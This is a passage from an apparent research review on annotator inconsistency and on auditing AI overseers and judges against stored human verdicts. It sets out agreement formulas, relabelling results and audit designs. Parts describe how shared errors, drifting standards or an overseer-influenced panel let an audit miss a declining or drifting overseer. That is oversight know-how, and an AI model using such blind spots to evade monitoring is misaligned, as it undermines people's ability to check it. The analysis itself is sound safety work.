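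The majority label of the 22 people changed between rounds on 11.6% of the texts, compared with about one in four for a single person. The new majority differed from the dataset's published labels on 28.3% of the texts, so the panel's own inconsistency can't account for most of that difference. However, the published labels came from just two annotators, who may have been inconsistent too.

### Does consistency fall with time?

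Two earlier studies found that annotators became less consistent as the time between labellings grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers rate words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Workers rated 180 of them twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average, and differences became more common as the interval grew. Li and others (2010) studied word alignment, which means marking the words in a translation that correspond to those in the original. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, the annotators in that study became steadily less consistent as the interval went from one week to two weeks to a month.

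In the hate speech study, by contrast, people who returned after eight weeks were no less consistent than those who returned after two. The study takes this as support for the view that a two-week gap is long enough. The evidence is thin because each person returned only once, so comparing intervals also means comparing different people, and those who came back later may have been more or less careful than the others.

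There are at least two reasons why agreement might fall. People forget their first answer, so they can no longer repeat it from memory, and their standards may also move. Forgetting should stop mattering once the memory has gone, after which agreement should level off. If standards keep moving, agreement should keep falling. The hate speech result looks more like the first pattern and the word alignment result more like the second, but with three intervals in one study and 22 people in the other, neither shape is certain. (Agreement between different annotators also fell with the time between their labels in the Setswana tweets of Abdulmumin and colleagues, but that pattern had other possible causes.)

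Kiritchenko and Mohammad also showed workers four terms at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. Rankings from two separate groups of workers matched each other as closely as they did with rating scales, using only 30% as many judgments. This shows that comparisons give more reproducible results across groups than ratings do. The team didn't test whether individual workers were more likely to repeat a comparison than a rating.

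### Choosing who gets a kidney

People sometimes change their minds when asked to make the same comparison again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The team analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

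The team reports that people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. This counts departures from each person's most common answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the self-agreement figures above. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If they give it 94% of the time, two answers will differ about 11% of the time. By this second measure, the kidney choices were about as unstable as the crowd workers' labels.

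People answered most consistently on the easiest cases, in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistently when each patient had several features in their favour. The team also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random slips alone shouldn't produce that pattern, so some people apparently changed how they decided over the two weeks. Some began to consider fewer features, while others seemed to change at random.

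Keswani and colleagues separate legitimate changes, which come from reflection or experience, from arbitrary ones caused by things like tiredness. They argue that an AI system meant to follow people's moral views should track only the legitimate changes. But their data consist of choices, and they concede that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why a person changed. Someone who stops considering past crimes may have decided they are irrelevant, or may be tired of reading eight features.

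### Did the annotators learn?

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* that annotators learn as they label. Their 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. They read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques the person used, such as flattery or showing disappointment. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in one week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

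On average, annotators kept 65% of their technique labels in the second round. Krippendorff's alpha between each annotator's two sets of labels, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.442. Experts were more consistent (0.514) than non-experts (0.394). Annotators kept about 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", which has a visible pattern (an excessive request followed by a smaller one), but only 41% for the vaguer "liking".

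Markiewicz and colleagues think the changes show growing competence. Annotators worked faster the second time, felt more confident, and wrote more detailed descriptions of what the influence might lead to. They applied almost the same number of technique labels (1,821, then 1,816), but used "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often. Random wavering would move labels in both directions about equally, so these shifts are good evidence of a systematic change.

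The evidence that the change was an improvement is weaker. If annotators had been learning to recognise the same techniques, they should have agreed with each other more, but alpha between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. There was no answer key to check the labels against, and people can become faster and more confident while still labelling incorrectly. The annotators also rated the second round as more work and thought they had performed worse, which the team interprets as people becoming aware of their own mistakes.

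The team also tested whether language models did better with the later labels. It gave DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled dialogues as examples and had it label new ones. The model's score, which measures the overlap between the techniques it chose and those the annotators chose, rose from 0.521 with 30 early dialogues to 0.536 with 30 late ones. With three examples the difference was 0.001, well within the variation between runs. A smaller model scored 0.007 higher when trained on the late labels than on the early ones. When the team accepted techniques that only two of the five annotators had marked, instead of requiring a majority, there was no clear difference.

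Even the gain with 30 examples doesn't show that the later labels were better. The test labels came from the same annotators, who made them between the two rounds, so a model scored well if its examples resembled those labels. The annotators had received training on the techniques before they started, and after the first 30 dialogues the organisers held another session to clear up questions and misunderstandings. That session didn't use any dialogue as an example, but it came after the early labels and before both the test labels and the late ones. The later labels may therefore have matched the test better because the annotators had heard the same explanations before making both, or because they had settled into habits, good or bad. A fairer test would use labels from people outside the project.

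*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a change that looks even more like learning. Two annotators scored texts for subjectivity a second time, and their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.678) than either annotator's did with their own first scores. The annotators seem to have moved towards a shared standard.

But the researchers had chosen many of these texts because the first scores were far apart, in some cases by more than 50 points. As with the photographs chosen for ImageNetV2, the results that led to selection were partly due to chance, and that part wouldn't recur. The second scores would therefore be closer together even if nobody had learned anything, and they would match the first scores poorly.

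### What people repeat well

Annotators repeat some parts of a judgment more consistently than others. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The expert annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

| Myth | Kappa for where segments begin | Kappa for the functions |
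|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The expert had designed the seven categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low figures on the right. Many of the changes also followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert often went through much the same functions in each reading but started them one step earlier or later. Shvets noticed this pattern in the data and then designed the test for it, so it needs confirming on other readings.

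Shvets argues that the long intervals can't have caused the gap between boundaries and functions, because both come from the same readings. This holds only if time affects both equally. A text often gives visible cues for a new segment, such as a new speaker or place, but the reader has to remember what counts as "negotiation". Shvets recognises that separating rethinking over months from uncertainty in the moment would require a retest after a short interval.

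Three language models that read the myths repeatedly, in fresh sessions a short time apart, assigned functions more consistently than the expert did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets suggests that a supposedly human annotation whose labels are as stable as its boundaries might come from a model. One person's readings are too little evidence for such a test, and in another task a person's labels were as stable as the structure. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. Weeks or months later, without a record of earlier decisions, the expert gave a repeated formula the same parts of speech 99.3% of the time, the same links between words 100% of the time and the same names for those links 99.65% of the time.

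The Latin figures show how consistent people can be when a question has clear rules and a definite answer. The paper treats them as an upper bound, since repeated formulas are the easiest material. The expert was also correcting a parser's output rather than annotating from scratch, which would have made the labels more consistent if the parser made the same suggestions each time.

Annotators also seem very consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people rated the similarity of two AI answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale. They rated overall similarity first, then similarity in meaning and in form a day later. In each round, three pairs reappeared at least 12 items later with the answers swapped. The average rating moved by 0.33 points for overall similarity, 0.25 for form and 0.21 for meaning, and no rating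 moved by more than one point.

These small averages are compatible with the larger figures from the other studies. People repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, so they changed 19 of 72 ratings, or 26%. The changes look small because people could move by one step on the scale, whereas any change to a yes-or-no answer is a reversal. If an auditor converted the ratings into verdicts, some of the one-point moves would become reversals, for instance if 4 and above counted as "similar". The repeats came within the same round, when people could still remember a pair, and people judged how alike two answers were rather than which was better. It would therefore be risky to assume that people's preferences between AI answers are equally steady over months.

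### How much of a changed verdict can be inconsistency

For each study, the table shows how often the same person gave a different answer the second time. Only the kidney figures were converted to this measure.

| Judgment | Time between answers | Answers that changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of repeated Latin formulas | Weeks or months | Under 1% | *Correction as Annotation* |
| Which patient gets a kidney | Up to two weeks | About 11% to 32% | Keswani and colleagues |
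| Similarity of two AI answers, five points | Same round | 21% to 33% | Qiu and colleagues |
| Hateful or not | Two to eight weeks | 25.5% | Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) |
| Contested items from four tasks | Two weeks | 25.8% | Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) |
| Techniques used in a dialogue | At least two weeks | 35% of labels | Markiewicz and colleagues |
| Sentiment of a word, nine points | Minutes to days | 37% | Kiritchenko and Mohammad |

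When questions call for interpretation, a person may change a quarter of their answers when asked again, even if neither they nor the question has changed. The figure depends on how hard the items are and how many options people have, so an auditor can't apply it to a different set of verdicts.

A good overseer may disagree with a judge's stored verdicts less often than the judge changes their own answers. Suppose the judge changes 25.5% of yes-or-no answers between two occasions, like the average person in the hate speech study, and the overseer always gives the judge's most frequent answer. If the judge wavers equally on every item, they give their usual answer 85% of the time, so the overseer will disagree with 15% of the stored verdicts. If the judge always gives the same answer on some items and answers yes or no with equal probability on the rest, the overseer will disagree with about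 25%. Disagreement in this range could be due entirely to the judge's inconsistency, although it could also hide a real fault in the overseer.

The direction of the changes helps distinguish a shift in an annotator's standards from noise. Noise turns about as many yeses into noes as noes into yeses, so the overall share of yeses stays roughly the same. If most changes go one way, as with the labels for "liking" and "labeling", the annotator's standards have probably shifted. A third round also helps, because if the changes are only noise, the third answers will match the first as often as the second answers did. If the standards are shifting steadily, the third answers will match the second more often than the first.

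But neither check can distinguish learning from drift, because both are lasting changes in one direction. Two moderators might label posts for a month and both end up calling fewer of them hateful. One has learned that a phrase she took for a slur is a term a community uses for itself, while the other has read so many vicious posts that mild ones no longer bother him. Their repeat answers could be identical. Asking them which answer they now stand behind wouldn't show which one had learned, since both would presumably defend the later one.

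To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs evidence from outside the repeated answers. Stored reasons would help here too, because somebody could check the first moderator's reason. Auditors could also mix in items with an answer key. Learning should bring people's answers closer to the key, while drift should take them further away. That works for Latin grammar, and for hate speech if a written policy defines it. When the question is what a person finds hateful, or who deserves a kidney, there is no key, and someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later answers should count.

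## Can old verdicts serve as a fixed baseline for auditing overseers?

Suppose an auditor stored a set of human verdicts two years ago and now finds that an overseer disagrees with them more often than it used to. The overseer may have got worse, but some of the old verdicts may also have been wrong, some cases may have two defensible answers, and the old judges might not have repeated all of their own answers. Most of the argument below is an inference from datasets, and the closest evidence comes from relabelling the data that developers use to train and judge chatbots.

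### Relabelled preference and safety data

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a kind of overseer, and people's choices are the verdicts it learns from.

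In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), Yeh, Wang and colleagues relabelled 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a popular set of such comparisons. Three members of their lab judged whether the originally chosen response in each pair was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. The majority reversed the original choice for 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad for another 25%. With only 160 pairs, the true reversal rate could plausibly be between 18% and 32%.

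Some of the reversals look like corrections. In one conversation, a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for other ideas. The original annotators chose a response that claims to be an expert on board games and offers to invent one. They rejected a response that suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. In other pairs, both responses are bad. When a user asked whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, both responses gave advice on it, but the original annotators had no "both are bad" option. Whether an overseer matches their choice on such a pair is therefore very weak evidence about the overseer.

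We don't know how many of the reversals were corrections, because the team published causes only for pairs in which it judged both responses bad and pairs on which its own annotators disagreed. It attributed 37% of the disagreements to different thresholds (for example, how unhelpful a response must be to count as bad), 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to mistakes. Mistakes are presumably more common among the reversals.

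An AI judge's score also depends on whose verdicts the auditor uses. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared the same 209 pairs of responses. An AI system's judgments matched those of trained in-house annotators on 64% of the pairs and those of annotators hired from the public on 44%. Annotators within a single group often disagree too. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the annotators of MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons, disagreed about which response was better on roughly 39% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

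Safety labels change as well. WildGuardMix is a collection of requests to chatbots, each labelled safe or harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled some of these requests and kept 72.5% of the labels. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, the share labelled harmful rose by only about 3 percentage points, and an auditor who tracked only that share would have seen little change. Some of the original labels seem to have come from automated labelling, so this may be a comparison of human labels with machine labels rather than with earlier human labels.

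"Harmful" can also describe either a request alone or the whole exchange. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge all agreed on the label for 948 of 1,050 request-response pairs. But labels for the request alone matched labels for the whole exchange on only about 57% to 63% of the pairs, mostly because chatbots often answer malicious requests safely. If an auditor's stored verdicts cover requests and the overseer judges exchanges, most of the disagreement will come from that mismatch.

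People contradict themselves on this kind of data too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which people give scores from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons of equivalent requests, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

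When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, though. Annotators who score nearly every request close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so removing inconsistent annotators may select strict people as well as careful ones.

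### Missed errors in medical answers

Old verdicts can also miss most of what they were meant to record. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, divided chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases into sections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked the sections that contained factual errors, as did the language model GPT-5, acting as an AI judge. Medical experts and fact-checkers then ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. The first annotators had disagreed with each other on 402 of these, and only the AI judge had reported an error in another 389.

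The table shows how the same AI judge scores against three sets of reference verdicts. Precision is the share of errors the judge reported that are also marked as errors in the reference, and recall is the share of errors marked in the reference that the judge reported.

| Reference verdicts | Sections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections on which the first annotators all agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
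| The same, plus the medical experts' rulings | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' rulings | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

The first annotators had unanimously found an error in only six sections. An auditor who relied on their verdicts would have concluded that nearly all of the judge's reports were false alarms, but the experts confirmed most of those reports.

The 90% figure is probably too favourable. The judge supplied nearly half of the sections that the experts reviewed, and an error that neither the judge nor any annotator had noticed was unlikely to enter the reference. When Cecil and Freedman ran the judge again and scored its new reports, which no expert had reviewed, both precision and recall fell. The experts weren't a firm standard either, since medical experts agreed on 81% of the 114 sections that two of them reviewed, and fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203.

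### The case for a frozen baseline

Verdicts from 2024 can't reflect an influence that began in 2026. If a popular chatbot gradually persuades people that some kind of conduct is acceptable, today's judges may shift along with the overseer, and comparing the two could miss a change that older verdicts would reveal. The old record has to stay secure, so that nobody can alter verdicts to suit the overseer, and secret, because a developer might otherwise train the overseer on it.

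The third argument is that mistakes in the old verdicts do limited damage if they have nothing to do with the overseer's mistakes. Suppose every case has a right answer, which is either yes or no. The overseer is right on a share *q* of the cases, and the reference verdicts are wrong on a share *e*. The overseer agrees with the reference when both are right and when both are wrong, since with only two possible answers two wrong verdicts must be the same. If the overseer is right equally often on the cases where the reference is wrong and on the others, then

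agreement = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e − 2qe

Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds 1 − 2e points of agreement. The table shows what an auditor would see if one overseer were right on 83% of cases and another on 92%.

| Reference verdicts that are wrong | Agreement of the 83% overseer | Agreement of the 92% overseer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 9.0 points |
| 5% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 8.1 points |
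| 12% | 75.1% | 81.9% | 6.8 points |
| 25% | 66.5% | 71.0% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |

Errors in the reference verdicts shrink the measured gap between two overseers, but the better one still scores higher as long as fewer than half of those verdicts are wrong. With more than two possible answers, the details change because two wrong verdicts can differ, but the better overseer still scores higher if the reference is usually right.

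Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a more general formula for people who check a model's answers. It allows them to accept wrong answers at one rate and reject right answers at another, and it reduces to the formula above if the two rates are equal. An auditor who knows the error rate can work backwards to the overseer's accuracy:

q = (agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

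With 12% of the reference wrong and agreement at 75.1%, this gives an accuracy of 83%. The auditor would need about 2.3 times as many cases to estimate that accuracy as precisely as with a perfect reference. The auditor also has to know *e*, and Choi and colleagues point out that one label per item isn't enough to find the accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the labellers were.

### When the overseer shares the old mistakes

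The argument fails if the overseer and the old judges tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose an auditor compares an earlier version of an overseer with a later one on 1,000 cases with yes-or-no verdicts, 120 of them wrong.

| | Earlier overseer | Later overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 880 correct verdicts | 800 | 820 |
| Matches among the 120 wrong verdicts | 90 | 20 |
| Agreement with the reference | 890 (89%) | 840 (84%) |
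| Cases judged correctly | 800 + 30 = 830 (83%) | 820 + 100 = 920 (92%) |

An overseer is right when it agrees with a correct old verdict or disagrees with a wrong one. The later overseer does better on both kinds of case, but its agreement with the old verdicts falls by 5 points because it no longer repeats 70 of the old mistakes. An auditor who saw only the agreement rate would report that the overseer had drifted.

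The earlier overseer could have learned those mistakes by training on the same judges' verdicts, as models trained on ImageNet's labels probably did. Shared mistakes violate a formal condition of Choi and colleagues' method for correcting an AI judge's measured error rates for human error. The method works only if, among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the AI judge's mistakes are independent of the people's.

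We can work out how far agreement can mislead. If *b* is the share of wrong reference verdicts that the overseer matches, then

change in agreement = change in accuracy + 2e × (change in b)

In the example, *b* fell from 75% to about 17%, which lowered agreement by 14 points, while the gain in accuracy raised it by 9. Since *b* can't change by more than 100 points, the changes in agreement and accuracy can't differ by more than 2e. With 12% of the reference wrong, that limit is 24 points, so a larger fall in agreement must include a real loss of accuracy. Smaller falls are ambiguous unless the auditor knows something about *b*.

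The mistakes can also hide a real decline. Suppose the earlier overseer changes so that it matches 770 of the correct verdicts instead of 800, and all 120 of the wrong ones instead of 90. Its agreement with the old verdicts stays at 89%, while its accuracy falls from 83% to 77%. An audit against the frozen baseline would miss the decline, which is arguably the more dangerous error because the auditor has no reason to look further.

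### When no answer is the right one

The formula assumes that every case has a right answer, but many cases involving AI systems don't. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases from PRISM, the other dataset in their study, in which an annotator had given the same chatbot exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They concluded that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference. One person scored the exchange "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they thought the annotator had formed an opinion on the spot, based on what came to mind. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, presumably because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

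An auditor can drop the greeting from the baseline. The answer about Kanye West is harder because neither score is an error. Agreement with a stored verdict on such a case measures how closely the overseer matches the judgment of one group of people on one occasion.

A frozen baseline can still help an auditor looking for a hidden influence, because if an overseer moves away from the old panel's verdicts, something has changed. The baseline can't show whether the change is for the better. The formula still applies, with *q* as how often the overseer gives the more popular verdict and *e* as how often the old panel missed it by chance. On questions that divide people 60 to 40, a panel of five misses the more popular verdict 32% of the time, so a 10-point change in *q* would change the overseer's agreement with the panel by only 3.6 points.

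Public views may also have changed. Yeh and colleagues give the example of ideas about inclusivity, which can shift with cultural changes, new laws or new ethical arguments, so that verdicts from a few years ago no longer reflect what people want. An overseer that followed such a change would disagree with the old verdicts and agree with today's. Whether that is drift depends on what the overseer was meant to follow. If a company approved it to apply a written policy, the standard at the time of approval applies until someone changes the policy. If it was meant to reflect public opinion, the old verdicts are out of date. Someone has to choose the standard before the audit, because the verdicts don't show which one applies.

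A baseline limited to cases on which everyone agreed would be easier to interpret but slower to reveal a problem. This is because an overseer under outside influence would probably shift first on the contested cases, where a small push is enough to change a verdict.

### Storing the votes and the question

The easiest improvement is to keep the individual votes as well as the final verdict. An auditor can then work out how often an ordinary judge would disagree with the majority. Suppose that half of the cases divide people 60 to 40 and the other half 95 to 5. A new human judge would disagree with the majority on about 40% of the first half and 5% of the second, or 22.5% overall. An overseer with the same overall rate may be behaving like one more judge, but not if most of its disagreements are on the cases where 95% of people agree.

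This takes a fair number of votes. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, a panel of five typically misses the true share by about 22 points, and a panel of 100 by about 5 points. Few auditors can collect 100 votes on every case. They could collect a few votes on each case and many more on a random sample, to show at least how contested the whole set is.

The full protocol matters as much as the votes. The relabelled safety data would be hard to interpret if we didn't know whether people had judged the request or the whole exchange. It is also useful to record which options the judges had, since half of the "changed" verdicts in Yeh's relabelled preference data were ones the original annotators couldn't have chosen.

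But a complete record doesn't remove mistakes that the judges shared, such as taking a sidewinder for a horned viper.

### Asking a fresh panel

A fresh panel can reveal shared mistakes if its members don't share them. At the time of the audit, new judges who haven't been exposed to the suspected influence relabel the old cases under the old protocol, without seeing the old verdicts or the overseer's. The auditor can then compare the old verdicts, the overseer's and the new panel's.

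| What the auditor finds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The new judges repeat the old verdicts and the overseer departs from them | The overseer has drifted, or it notices something that both panels missed |
| The new judges and the overseer depart from the old verdicts in the same way | The old verdicts were wrong, standards have moved, or the influence has reached the new judges |
| The new judges depart from the old verdicts and the overseer repeats them | The overseer has learned the old panel's mistakes or its outdated standards |
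| The new judges disagree among themselves | The case is contested, and one verdict on it is weak evidence either way |

The new judges don't have to be much more accurate than the old ones. Suppose they are wrong on 10% of the 1,000 cases, against 12% for the old panel, but their mistakes are independent of both overseers' mistakes. By the agreement formula, they would match the earlier overseer on 76.4% of the cases and the later one on 83.6%. The better overseer is ahead again, mainly because the new judges' errors are independent.

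Yeh and colleagues suggest collecting people's preferences on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, as researchers already do in fields such as information retrieval. Their aim is to keep training data in step with changing values, but an auditor could use the same data to compare how much the overseer's verdicts had changed between two dates with how much people's preferences had.

The comparison also needs a measure of how consistent each judge is. Some of the new judges should judge the same cases twice, a few weeks apart, since a person may change a quarter of their answers on questions that call for interpretation. If the new judges disagree with the old verdicts no more often than they disagree with their own earlier ones, there is little evidence that standards have changed.

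Judges whom the influence hasn't reached are hard to find. If the suspected influence is a chatbot that most people use, non-users are probably older, poorer or living somewhere else, and may have judged differently all along. The auditor could instead recruit a panel of heavy users and a panel of non-users, and compare how far each has moved from the old verdicts. Some of the difference between the panels would still come from their members' backgrounds. If the old record includes the judges' backgrounds, the auditor can check whether people like those in the two panels already disagreed with each other before the influence began.

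### Which cases to relabel

Relabelling everything is expensive, but reopening only the disputed cases favours the overseer, as it favoured the language models that Nahum and colleagues tested. In the example, the earlier overseer disputes 110 verdicts, and perfect reviewers would side with it on 30. It would then agree with 92% of the corrected verdicts, although its real accuracy is 83%. The later overseer disputes 160 verdicts, and the reviewers would side with it on 100, which would raise its agreement to 94%. Its real lead of 9 points would appear to be only 2.

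If the auditor has kept the earlier overseer's verdicts, it is better to relabel only the cases on which the two versions differ. Where they give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases can't affect the gap between them. In the example, the versions differ on at least 90 cases, and relabelling those would recover the 9 points. The new judges shouldn't know which verdict came from which version.

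This shows whether the overseer has improved, but not how good it is. The undisputed cases include mistakes that both versions and the old judges share. To estimate how many such mistakes there are, the auditor also needs a random sample of those cases.

### When the new judges are influenced

The main objection to refreshing a baseline is that the new verdicts may have moved in the same direction as the overseer. Suppose an overseer has come to accept 100 harmful requests that it used to reject. New judges working alone might reject 90 of them. If the judges first read the overseer's reasons for accepting each request and are persuaded half the time, they reject about 45, and an audit against their verdicts finds only half as much drift. Their mistakes fall on the same cases where the overseer has drifted, so they are no longer independent of it. The frozen verdicts, whatever their other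 faults, would still mark all 100 as harmful.

Developers already use AI to refresh labels. *Protect* (2025), a paper by a team building filters for companies' AI systems, found that many labels in public safety datasets came from keyword matching. The team had a model generate reasoning, an explanation and a proposed new label for each item, and labels could change in either direction. This may well have improved them, since keyword matching is a crude way to find harmful text. But an overseer built on a related model would look more accurate than it is when judged against the new labels.

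People who see an AI system's comments may be influenced without noticing. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts first judged each section alone, then read the comments from the first annotators and the AI judge, and could then revise their rulings. Some who had seen no error at first, or had wanted to do more research, reported an error after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman showed the experts these comments because comments can point out things that even an expert misses. But they warn of "undue influence when a comment is compelling but incorrect," and they don't establish how many revisions were improvements. The video annotators who saw a model's suggested segments may have similarly moved towards them.

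The order Cecil and Freedman used is worth copying because it leaves a record of what each expert thought before reading anything. An auditor could also have a random half of the new judges work without AI assistance. If the assisted half sides with the overseer more often, the assistance is either helping them see real mistakes or pulling them towards the overseer's view. Cases with a checkable answer, such as a factual claim that turned out to be false, can show which is more likely.

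So I would keep the frozen verdicts even after collecting fresh ones, and never overwrite them.

 If the two sets come apart, the auditor has to explain the difference before trusting either.

### What recent methods assume about human labels

Several methods published in 2026 compare AI judges with human labels. An auditor could borrow from them, but each makes assumptions about the labels that old verdicts may not meet.

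Choi and colleagues ask when an AI judge can save human work in measuring a model's accuracy. A judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, but a developer can correct its overall acceptance rate if people measure both error rates on a sample. The team had eight models check each other's answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal conditions, using a judge took fewer human labels than directly checking a random sample for only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

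A judge can look accurate and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would also have been right about 81% of the time, without finding any mistakes. The main analysis treats the human labels as always correct, which is reasonable for questions with an answer key. An auditor who calibrated a judge on flawed old verdicts would be measuring how well it imitates the old judges.

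*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses AI judgments to choose which items people label. Every item has some chance of selection, and each label counts in inverse proportion to that chance. If an auditor reviewed half of the disputed verdicts and 5% of the others, a label from the first group would count twice and one from the second 20 times. This weighting removes the bias from reviewing mostly disputed cases, even if the AI judges are biased. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach the precision that the best competing method reached with about 1,100.

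However, the method treats the human label as the truth and assumes that labels come from a distribution that never changes. If people's standards shift during the audit, the method has no fixed quantity to estimate. It is therefore better suited to audits that collect human labels within a short period than to those that mix old and new verdicts.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) assumes that many judgments have no truth to check against. The test takes panels of human labels, replaces one label per item with the AI system's, and measures whether the panel's agreement falls. By default, the AI system passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%, allowing for sampling error. The team tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. An auditor could run the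 test on an old panel's stored votes without knowing who cast them.

The test rewards agreement with the annotators, even when they share a mistake. An AI system that recognised the sidewinder would lower agreement in a panel that had labelled it a viper, so the later overseer in the example could fail a test that the earlier one passed. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale like kappa. They also propose running it separately on different groups of annotators, because an AI system can agree with the pool overall while disagreeing with a minority in it.

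In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) use stored human votes as a baseline for language models. They had 32 models label items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human votes per item from 2020, and compared how the models' votes and the human votes were divided. They call the human votes an empirical target, not an error-free one, which avoids assuming that the majority is right. Together, the 32 models came about as close to the human division as two to four randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. Adding more models barely helps because they make similar mistakes, and Li, Yu and Li estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would match at most four people.

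An auditor who can't recruit enough fresh human judges can't make up the shortfall with AI judges. Thirty-two AI judges may vote heavily one way, but if the overseer is a similar model, they will share many of its mistakes.
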